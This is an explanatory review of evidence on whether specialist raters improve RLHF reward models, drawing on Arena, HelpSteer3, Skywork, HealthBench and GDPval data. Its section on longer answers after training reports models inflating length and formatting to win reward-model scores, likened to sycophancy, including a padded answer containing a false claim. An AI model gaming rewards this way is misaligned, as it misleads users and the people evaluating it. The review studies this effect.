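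A general dislike of AI writing would matter less in RLHF than it did in this experiment. RLHF raters usually compare two AI answers, so the dislike would affect their vote only if one answer had more of the disliked habits. This also makes the study less useful to developers, since it doesn't show how much trained and general readers would disagree about two AI passages. The passages were also too short to test plot or structure, and the models date from 2024.

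### Researchers judging scientific answers

Answers about scientific research are easier to check than fiction, because a reader can look up whether a cited paper supports a claim. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting website for researchers, modeled on Chatbot Arena. A researcher asks a question about the scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterize. The site finds relevant passages in papers and gives the same passages to two models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the researcher votes for the better one.

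The first phase involved 102 researchers from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The project collected 20,832 votes.

The votes were very consistent for open-ended questions. As a check, the team had a second researcher with a similar background judge 400 of the same pairs. The two agreed 82% of the time (kappa 0.76), ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When researchers judged their own pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

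The site is also open to the public. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 votes from outside the original group. They couldn't assess 17 of them because they didn't know the subject well enough, which shows how narrow expertise can be even among researchers. They considered 74% of the rest clearly reasonable and 9% wrong, but they may have been lenient because they were reviewing choices someone else had already made.

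AI judges were poor at predicting researchers' votes. On 2,000 pairs with a clear winner, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick did so 57.5% of the time, not much better than chance. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the researchers' votes contained a good deal of information that these judges could not reproduce.

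No lay group judged SciArena's answers, so the project can't directly show what researchers notice that others miss. The closest comparison is with Search Arena, where general users vote on answers from models that search the web. Zhao and colleagues estimated how several features of an answer affected researchers' votes and compared the results with Search Arena's. A positive estimate means the feature helps an answer win.

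| Feature | Researchers on SciArena | Users of Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

General users on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while researchers on SciArena penalized them. If these effects are measured on the same scale as Arena's style coefficients, an answer with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations than an otherwise equal answer would win about 57% of the time on Search Arena and 46% on SciArena. This disagreement is better evidence of expertise than a difference in literary taste, because a citation that doesn't support its claim is a defect by any standard.

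The two sites differ in other ways, though. SciArena draws its sources from the scholarly literature and removes most formatting, and its questions are more specialized. An AI model also labeled which of SciArena's citations supported their claims. General users may not have opened the links. Many people could catch an irrelevant citation if they took the time, although following a technical paper often takes training.

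### The early Arena votes that matched experts'

The main counterevidence comes from Chatbot Arena's early votes, where Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters and experts agreed 73–83% of the time. If that held for today's models, expert preferences would add little on everyday questions.

The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because one model won most of the contests. Against Llama 2, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the time according to ordinary voters and 89.4% according to one of the experts. Even if each had picked winners at those rates without looking at the answers, they would have agreed on

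0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

or about 75% of contests. They actually agreed on 73%. Across all four comparisons between ordinary voters and an expert, chance alone would produce agreement of 67–75%. (This treats every vote as a win or a loss, so ties could change the numbers somewhat.) The two experts weren't always much better. They agreed on 90% of the Llama 2 contests, compared with 79% by chance, but on only 79% of the GPT-3.5 contests, compared with 76%.

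SciArena's 82% agreement, with its kappa of 0.76, is more meaningful than a similar figure from these contests.

The early Arena votes show that a crowd can identify the stronger model. Ordinary voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 76–81% of its contests and experts gave it 83–89%, so the crowd understated the gap. This supports using a crowd to rank models that differ a lot, but it is much weaker support for training a reward model on the crowd's votes, because a reward model has to learn which answer is better in each pair.

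### Harder questions on Arena

LMArena seems to offer a more recent comparison. It compared 139 models' scores on general and expert prompts, with style control on. Claude Opus 4.5 was just behind Grok 4.1 on general prompts but well ahead of it on expert ones. On LMArena's scale, this means Opus would win about 49% of general contests against Grok and 65% of expert ones. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones.

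LMArena attributes such differences to experts' higher standards. But the expert ranking selects votes by their prompts, and a good prompt is only indirect evidence of what the voter knows. LMArena's help page defines the expert ranking as covering "prompts created by expert contributors". It also defines its occupational rankings by their prompts, and doesn't mention any test of voters' knowledge. People usually vote on their own prompts, so someone who asks an advanced question about tax law probably knows more about it than the average visitor, but may also be a student who copied the question from an exam.

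Harder questions could change the ranking even if the voters stayed the same. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost 9. These models tend to do better on difficult problems, and a lay voter can sometimes notice when an answer fails completely. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, since Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that a single overall score often hides how much models' performance varies by type of prompt.

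Scale AI's voting platform, Showdown, has better information about its voters than Arena does. Scale Labs took users' most recent job titles from their résumés and had a language model sort them into 12 professions. But users ask their own questions, so a doctor and an accountant will rarely see the same two answers. To separate the effect of the voter from that of the question, Scale or Arena would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers.

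### Which tasks divide the two groups

The largest measured disagreement is over literary writing by prompted models, where trained and general readers had opposite preferences. The disagreement shrank when the AI writing improved, but trained readers still liked that writing less than general readers did. In science, researchers and other voters treat irrelevant citations differently, which suggests that researchers are better judges, but nobody has measured how much better by having both groups judge the same answers. On general questions, ordinary users and experts favored the same model in the early Arena votes.

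On some everyday tasks, there is little for experts to notice that other readers would miss. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on movie recommendations. A film critic and a casual viewer may disagree about the recommendations, but perhaps neither model's answer is better.

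It is less clear how much experts and other readers disagree about medicine and programming, because none of these voting platforms has compared clinicians with patients, or programmers with people who can't code, on the same answers. How much they disagree probably depends on whether mistakes show up in use. Anyone can see that a game doesn't start, but it takes a programmer to notice that the code exposes users' passwords. A patient can tell that an explanation is confusing but may not spot a dangerous dose.

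A developer could measure the gap between experts and lay raters in each subject by giving both groups the same few hundred pairs of responses, including some with mistakes that specialists planted. If lay raters catch the mistakes as often as experts do, the developer can save the money it would have spent on experts in that subject.

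## Whether training on specialists' preferences gives better models

An expert may notice mistakes that a lay rater misses. But a developer benefits only if the reward model learns to penalize those mistakes from a limited number of comparisons, and the language model then improves when trained against the reward model's scores.

### NVIDIA's specialist dataset

The chip company NVIDIA has released a large public dataset that relies partly on specialists. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. The raters compared answers from 17 models and could use a search engine but not a chatbot. The dataset has four parts:

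| Part | Comparisons | Requirement for raters | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No subject expertise | 8.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 3.6% |

Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If only one rater in five notices an error, this filter discards that rater's judgment.

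The remaining judgments agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but that is little evidence of expertise. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported that removing outliers and ties raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88 in an earlier NVIDIA dataset. In the new dataset, the general raters agreed as closely as the science graduates did.

NVIDIA tested its reward models on two benchmarks made of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. RM-Bench takes a good answer, plants a small error in a copy, and varies the length and formatting of both. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Guessing would score 50% on either. All the reward models in this table started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

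| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, science and code (the "English" model) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General only | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science only | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |

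Wang and colleagues emphasize that their reward models score about 10 points higher than the best ones the two benchmarks' creators had reported. When the starting model is the same, training on their dataset instead of the best earlier one adds about 5 points on each benchmark, and no single model achieves both gains.

Even those 5 points can't be credited to expertise alone, because the new dataset is also over four times as large as the earlier NVIDIA dataset, adds code, and draws its general and science prompts from a more recent collection. The filtering was similar, and Scale AI supplied the raters for the earlier dataset and for the English parts of the new one, but another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters. The other two earlier datasets differ even more from the new one, since they combine human and AI labels from several sources.

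### What the specialists added

The general and science parts allow the closest comparison between ordinary raters and specialists, because they share a vendor, a source of prompts and a filter. The model trained on the science part scored 1.3 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.8 points lower on JudgeBench than the one trained on the general part, with about a quarter as many comparisons. Each specialist judgment may have taught the model more, or comparisons beyond the first few thousand may add little. Training on equal numbers from each part would have helped distinguish these explanations, but NVIDIA doesn't report such a test.

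NVIDIA also removed one part at a time from the full dataset. Removing the science judgments lowered the RM-Bench score by 1.4 points, removing the general ones lowered it by 1.3, and removing the code ones lowered it by 1.9. But each removal raised the JudgeBench score, by between 1.4 and 2.0 points. If specialist judgments were the main source of the gain, removing them should have lowered the scores clearly more than removing the general ones did.

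The best conventional model on RM-Bench was trained only on the preferences of the multilingual raters, whom the vendor had selected for fluency in languages such as Chinese and Korean. RM-Bench is in English and covers subjects such as mathematics and programming, so these raters' qualifications had little to do with the test.

The model trained only on programmers' judgments did poorly on code, scoring 65.5% on RM-Bench's code section and 54.8% on JudgeBench's. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because both benchmarks measure only whether the code is correct, while NVIDIA told its raters to consider comments and coding style as well. This seems plausible, since the code model chose correctly 94.0% of the time when the better answer was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse answer was.

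The JudgeBench figure is weak evidence, though, because the coding section apparently has only 42 pairs (the published scores are all multiples of 1/42). The code model got 23 right and the general model got 25. On RM-Bench's code section, the code model scored 2.4 points higher than the general model but 3 points lower than the science model.

Programmers have good reason to prefer well-commented code, since other people have to maintain it. But a developer who asks experts for an overall preference may get a reward model that is no better at detecting bugs.

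Some evidence suggests that the specialists paid more attention to accuracy. Words such as "accurate" and "wrong" appeared in 62% of the science raters' explanations and 49% of the general raters', although raters are likely to use such words more when judging answers to science questions. The dataset can't show how much experts help in medicine, law or finance, because NVIDIA told raters to skip requests for advice in those fields.

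### Longer answers after training

NVIDIA then trained a Llama model against three of its reward models. An AI judge scored the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Reward model | Arena-Hard score | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama) | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| English | 87.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model, from HelpSteer2 data | 80.7 | 3,558 |

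Training with the English reward model gave the largest gain, and the resulting model also led on two other benchmarks. But its answers became more than three times as long, and their average number of headings rose from 0.6 to 9. Training with the earlier reward model achieved about three quarters of the gain with answers only 18% longer. NVIDIA reports no human ratings of the trained models and no scores corrected for length, so it's unclear how much of the remaining quarter reflects better answers rather than longer or more heavily formatted ones.

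The English reward model was strongly biased toward longer answers. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. In the English parts of the data, the answers raters preferred were only 9–19% longer than those they rejected, so reinforcement learning greatly amplified a modest preference for length, as it can with sycophancy.

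Wang and colleagues suspect that general raters who knew little about a subject liked the extra explanation. That can't be the only reason, because the answers the specialists preferred were longer too, and by a wider margin in code.

One of the paper's examples shows the risk. The trained model was asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. It added a guide to the notation, software suggestions and tips on composing. The guide wrongly says that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone instead of an octave. A beginner might welcome the guide and not notice the error.

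The multilingual reward model was the most accurate of the three on RM-Bench but produced the smallest improvement in the trained model. A developer therefore can't compare experts with lay raters by the reward model's accuracy alone.

### Specialists' judgments compared with Arena votes

The Chinese company Skywork AI used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets, including NVIDIA's dataset and two sets of Arena votes. The results are in an appendix to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, is a useful comparison.

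| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 59.6 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 62.5 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |

NVIDIA's dataset beat the Arena votes by about 6 points on average, with far fewer comparisons. Its largest advantage was on RM-Bench, where length and formatting can mislead a reward model. But on PPE Correctness, which uses questions with known answers, both sets of Arena votes did slightly better. On JudgeBench, the smaller Arena set matched NVIDIA's.

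This fits poorly with the argument for experts, under which the gains should be largest on those tests. Nearly half of NVIDIA's comparisons came from general raters, so the result isn't a clean comparison of specialists with the public. Still, it suggests that the dataset's main advantage was less bias toward style rather than better recognition of correct answers. The AI-labeled dataset also matched or beat NVIDIA's in every column.

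Specialists' judgments can also help a developer decide which public votes to trust. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses 155,577 Arena votes and a smaller set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, whose labels came from qualified people or automatic checks. For each Arena vote, the method estimates whether counting it slightly more would help the reward model predict those trusted labels. It adjusts the vote's weight accordingly, trains the reward model further and repeats the process.

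On 6,796 other comparisons of the same kind, this weighting cut the average penalty for wrong predictions by 15%, to 0.578, so the penalty with unweighted votes must have been about 0.68. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693, so by this measure a reward model trained on raw Arena votes predicted the trusted labels hardly better than a coin flip. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from the raw votes.

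The improvement may come partly from favoring votes on science and coding prompts rather than from finding knowledgeable voters. Several of the researchers work at Arena, which has an interest in showing that its votes are useful. But the result suggests that a developer with some trusted judgments should hesitate to discard public votes.

### Ordinary raters with better tools

Skywork's reward models challenge the idea that better data requires specialists. The company gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and had fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the paper's authors, check a small share of them. AI models then labeled more comparisons, using similar human-checked ones as examples. The team repeated this eight times, concentrating on the kinds of comparisons its reward model got wrong, then used reward models to filter the rest. About 26 million comparisons remained.

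The raters made 2,000–3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total. These make up less than 0.5% of the final dataset. Skywork estimates that each judgment cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above NVIDIA's much larger conventional models. The human checks seem to have mattered a lot. In an early version of the project, the full method averaged 83.0 after eight rounds, compared with 74.5 when AI models labeled the data without human-checked examples.

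Skywork also tested how much the raters' tools mattered. The same people labeled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the team measured how much each set improved a reward model that began at 71.0:

| What the raters had | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | +3.2 |

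The three sets could have differed by up to 0.6 points anyway, so the gap between the first two rows may be due to chance. The effect in the last row is clearer. Raters became much more useful without gaining expertise, although part of that benefit came from the AI assistants' knowledge.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could not easily judge some of the comparisons. They considered AI models with tools the only practical way to judge these unless a developer pays for experts. They did not test how well experts would have done.

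### Experiments that change only the rater

*EditScore* (2025) comes closer to isolating the rater's effect with an experiment on image editing, though both raters were AI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 separately labeled the same data, and researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels. GPT-5 was the more accurate rater (75.5% against 70.5%), but the two reward models were almost equally accurate (63.8% and 63.7%). The image editor trained with GPT-5's labels scored slightly lower than the one trained with GPT-4.1's, even when GPT-5 was the judge.

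The researchers attribute this to the wider spread of scores from the reward model based on GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of different outputs, so it has less to learn from when the scores are close together. The final difference was small, about 1%, and may not hold in other experiments, but it shows that a 5-point advantage in raters' accuracy can fail to produce a better trained model.

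With pairwise votes, accurate raters might instead widen the spread of scores. Given enough votes, a reward model learns a gap of 1.39 between two answers' scores if 80% of experts choose the better answer, but only 0.20 if 55% of lay raters choose it.

The MultiPref dataset could support a similar test with people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of the dataset's 10,461 answer pairs has two judgments from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A researcher could train one reward model on each group's votes, using the same prompts and answers. But the dataset's official labels combine all four judgments by majority vote, so testing against them would not show which group was right. The researcher would need separate test pairs where the better answer is already known.

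### What an expert's vote is worth

The earlier formula for the number of votes a reliable majority needs can also be used to work out when experts are worth paying for. For a rater who is right with probability *p*, the number is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)². This is 0.16/0.09, or 1.78, for an expert who is right 80% of the time, and 0.2475/0.0025, or 99, for a lay rater who is right 55% of the time. One expert vote is therefore worth about 56 lay votes, and experts are worthwhile if each of their votes costs less than about 56 times as much as a lay rater's.

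| Lay raters' accuracy | Lay votes equal to one expert vote | Most an expert vote is worth if a lay vote costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56 | $28 |
| 60% | 13.5 | $6.75 |
| 65% | 5.7 | $2.84 |
| 70% | 3.0 | $1.48 |
| 75% | 1.7 | $0.84 |

If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each comparison, each vote costs about $17, or 33 times as much as a $0.50 lay vote. The expert is better value only if lay raters are right less than about 56% of the time.

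That figure is close to the earlier estimate for skilled non-experts on GPQA's science questions. But those non-experts spent more than half an hour on each question, so their votes would have been expensive.

Improving lay raters' accuracy can be just as valuable. If better tools and more time raised their accuracy from 55% to 65%, each vote would be worth about ten times as much. A developer should therefore be willing to pay almost ten times as much per vote before turning to experts.

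These calculations assume that raters make independent errors, so they don't apply when most lay raters share a misconception. The table also overstates the value of cheap votes when a developer can't collect many on the same pair. With three votes per pair, the majority is right 90% of the time if each rater is right 80% of the time, but only 57% of the time if each rater is right 55% of the time.

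The benefit of specialists' preferences also depends on how good the reward model already is. Gehrmann notes that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, in which case only the highest-quality judgments can improve them further. Gehrmann also warns that people qualified to judge long answers are hard to hire.

Developers can save money by sending experts only the comparisons that need them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on the labels. They then had people correct a selection of the labels that the reward model fit poorly. By repeating this process, they matched the accuracy of a fully human-labeled dataset with 6–7% of the human judgments.

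At $17 per comparison, that would reduce the expert bill for 10,000 comparisons from $170,000 to about $11,000, plus the cost of the AI labels. However, the experiments used ordinary human preference data, not specialist questions. If the AI model consistently makes the same mistake, the reward model will learn it, and those comparisons will look easy. Experts check only a tiny sample of the easy cases, so they might never see the mistake.

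### A controlled test

A decisive experiment would give lay raters and experts the same pairs of answers from a current model. It should cover medicine, law and programming, plus an everyday subject where expertise shouldn't matter much. The researchers would select experts by their accuracy on pairs with known errors, because a degree doesn't prove that someone judges answers well.

Half of each group would work under ordinary conditions, and the other half would get more time, a search engine and the relevant documents. Everyone would get the same instructions, which should include separate questions about correctness and style. This design would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of better working conditions, which the NVIDIA and Skywork studies can't do.

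The researchers would then train reward models on several sets of data:

- equal numbers of votes from each of the four groups
- expert and lay votes that cost the same in total
- a mixture at that same cost, with a small set of expert votes determining how much each lay vote counts

To compare sets of preferences fairly, researchers would apply the same filter to all of them or to none, and repeat each training run several times to measure how much results vary by chance. Finally, they would train the same language model against each reward model and keep the average length of answers similar.

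A separate panel of specialists would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The original experts would tend to favor the model trained on their preferences, and AI judges may reward length and formatting. The main measure should be the share of answers with a serious error. The panel would have to check about 900 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 20% to 15%. Users should rate the same answers as well, in case the model that makes fewer errors is also harder to understand.

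## Where expert judgment runs out

The argument for replacing lay raters is that models have come to know more than those raters do. If models keep improving, they will eventually know more than experts too, and the same argument will then apply to replacing the experts.

Suppose an expert and a model answer a question with two possible answers. The expert is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. This table shows how often the expert is right in those cases.

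| Model's accuracy | Disagreements in which the expert is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

If a developer let this expert overrule a model that is right 95% of the time, about five in six of the changes would be for the worse.

But the table assumes that experts judge the model's answers by their own. An expert who reads the model's reasoning may find a flaw in it, or see that the model is right. The objection is decisive only if people lose the ability to judge good answers at about the same time as they lose the ability to write them.

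### Answers that physicians couldn't improve

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. It consists of 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). For each conversation, the physicians wrote a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do. For example, a rubric might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance. A language model then checks answers against the rubric.

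OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Those who worked without AI scored well below the models. Others tried to improve the models' answers, and succeeded with those from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not with those from its April 2025 models.

This is the most direct evidence that experts can run out of things to add, but it depends on how HealthBench scores answers. A long list of criteria rewards an answer that mentions everything, while clinicians typically write concise notes about what matters most, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out.

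The scoring can also overlook errors that a physician would fix. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted false claims into answers and had three models grade both versions by HealthBench's method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the graders scored only 0.60 to 0.66 at telling original answers from altered ones. A physician who deleted a false claim from a model's answer might have gained no points for it.

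Physicians also seem able to judge answers from models newer than the ones they couldn't improve on. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practicing US physicians compared answers to questions from their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote which answer. The systems were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. Physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed 74–77% of the time, depending on which aspect they were judging.

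Agreement gives a rough idea of accuracy. If two raters each pick the better answer with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 75% corresponds to an accuracy *p* of about 85%. The physicians' true accuracy could be lower, because they may prefer the same style, and raters agree more often by chance when one system wins most comparisons. Still, physicians choosing at random would have agreed only about half the time.

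### Professionals who judge each other's work

*GDPval*, another OpenAI test, covers work in 44 occupations, from nursing to film editing (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each had at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

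For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. One was by a human professional and the rest were by models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, where graders rated its work as good as the human's or better 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, that figure had risen to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Later announcements have not updated these figures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo ratings, which rank models relative to each other, on a variant of the test called GDPval-AA. The GPT-6 Astra announcement gave no GDPval result, as EconoTimes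 (2026) noted.

GDPval shows that models have caught up with professionals at producing the work. Professionals' judgments established that result, so it would be odd to conclude from it that professionals can no longer judge. Even the claim that models have caught up needs some care, because the headline figure counts ties in the model's favor. A grader who notices less therefore makes the model look better, as with the claims of parity in translation.

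Professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. By the formula above, two raters would agree that often if each were right about 82% of the time. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, which would make it right about 75% of the time. Both estimates are rough because the formula ignores ties.

Graders also sometimes disagreed about the verdict. When other professionals re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work over the human's. In about 3% of ratings, they judged GPT-5's work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A preference vote records a disputed loss and a catastrophic one in the same way.

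Appearance matters to professionals too. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because it formatted documents and laid out slides well, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Consultants have good reason to care how slides look, but a developer who collects only overall preferences from professionals will train the model partly on their taste in layout, much as NVIDIA's programmers rewarded tidy code.

In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Reviewing was nearly four times as fast, but at median wages each review still cost $86. At that price, 10,000 reviews would cost $860,000, and hiring very experienced professionals would cost more.

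### When the experts' own answers are wrong

In physics, models have begun to correct the experts who test them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3.

The team initially thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

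*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by models on six physics tests. They traced 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to faulty grading, and only 19 to the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed 98 physics questions on every attempt in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that academics wrote to be very hard for AI, but it was clearly at fault on 8 of them.

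Developers who trained models on the original answer keys would often have penalized correct answers. Verifiable rewards don't avoid this problem, because someone has to write the answer that the program checks against.

But the physicists could still recognize a correct answer after failing to produce one. They needed enough time and a reason to look again, and the model's different answer gave them that reason. When collecting data, a developer could have experts judge first, show them the model's reasoning whenever its answer differs from theirs, and then ask them to judge again. This carries some risk, since the evaluators in Wen's study often accepted persuasive arguments for wrong answers. It is probably safest in fields like physics, where an expert can check a derivation line by line.

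Medical evidence is often less conclusive than a derivation. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the simulation didn't establish whether patients would do better.

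The physicians in this comparison were generalists, whereas a developer who wanted preference data on rare diseases would hire specialists. The scores also measure how well physicians make a diagnosis, rather than how well they judge one. Physicians who knew 36% of the diagnoses and guessed on the rest would pick the right diagnosis over a wrong one 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64/2), by the same conversion as for GPQA. They might do better, because a named diagnosis can draw attention to evidence they had overlooked.

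Judging an answer has less of an advantage over producing one when nothing in the answer shows whether it's good. A physician may be unable to tell which of two treatment plans will work better over five years, and an investor may be unable to tell which of two forecasts will come true. Expert judgment could stop being useful sooner on such questions, even if experts can check every fact in both answers.

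### Experts with different tastes

Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still needed to choose the direction of research because, in their experience, agents that propose new research problems dwell on details a physicist would find dull. They didn't measure this, and they say other researchers may have had different experiences.

If experts are still needed for their taste, it matters whether they share one. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, assume that they don't, and train a separate reward model for each researcher. They collected 2,000 AI-generated research ideas in response to 400 requests, and two PhD researchers each rated all of them from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated the ideas. The team then tested how well each reward model predicted which of two ideas a given researcher had rated higher:

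| Reward model trained on ratings by | First researcher's choices | Second researcher's choices |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Second researcher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A researcher's own reward model was only 2 to 5 points more accurate than the other researcher's. This is modest evidence that experts need separate models, and two people are too few to show how much researchers differ in general. The researchers differed more from the language models than from each other, so a developer who replaced them with AI raters would have lost much of the information in their ratings.

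The evidence that this training produces better ideas is also weak. Each researcher compared 30 ideas from the model trained to their taste with 30 from GPT-4.1, an older general model. They preferred the trained model's idea in 36 of 60 pairs, and coin flips would produce a result at least that good about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own model with ideas from the other researcher's model, which would have tested whether personal taste made the difference.

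Experts also disagree on questions that seem less like matters of taste. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 physicians' judgments of whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Their kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, a little below the figure for trained readers judging the quality of prompted AI fiction.

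Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Most of the variation came from how individual physicians reacted to specific cases. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers can reduce disagreement by giving physicians more complete cases, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

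A language model can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians rated how well clinicians had recorded patients' histories. Two physicians' ratings were within one point of each other 77.8% of the time, while GPT-4.1's were within one point of a physician's 87.0% of the time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 was more accurate, since a rater who always chose a middling score would also do well on this measure. Agreement on whether the clinician had made any error was low, with a kappa of 0.26 between physicians and about 0.3 between physicians and models.

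Developers can average out random disagreement by collecting more expert votes on each pair. But if the experts want different things, more votes will only show that they are split, and the developer has to decide whose preference to follow.

### Too few experts, and some who cut corners

Extra votes are hardest to get in the most specialized subjects. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and say one person often couldn't attempt all the problems even in a single area, such as quantum field theory. Ansari and colleagues had dozens of physicists at Yale and elsewhere, but left 14 of the 70 problems on one test unexamined because they lacked people with the right expertise.

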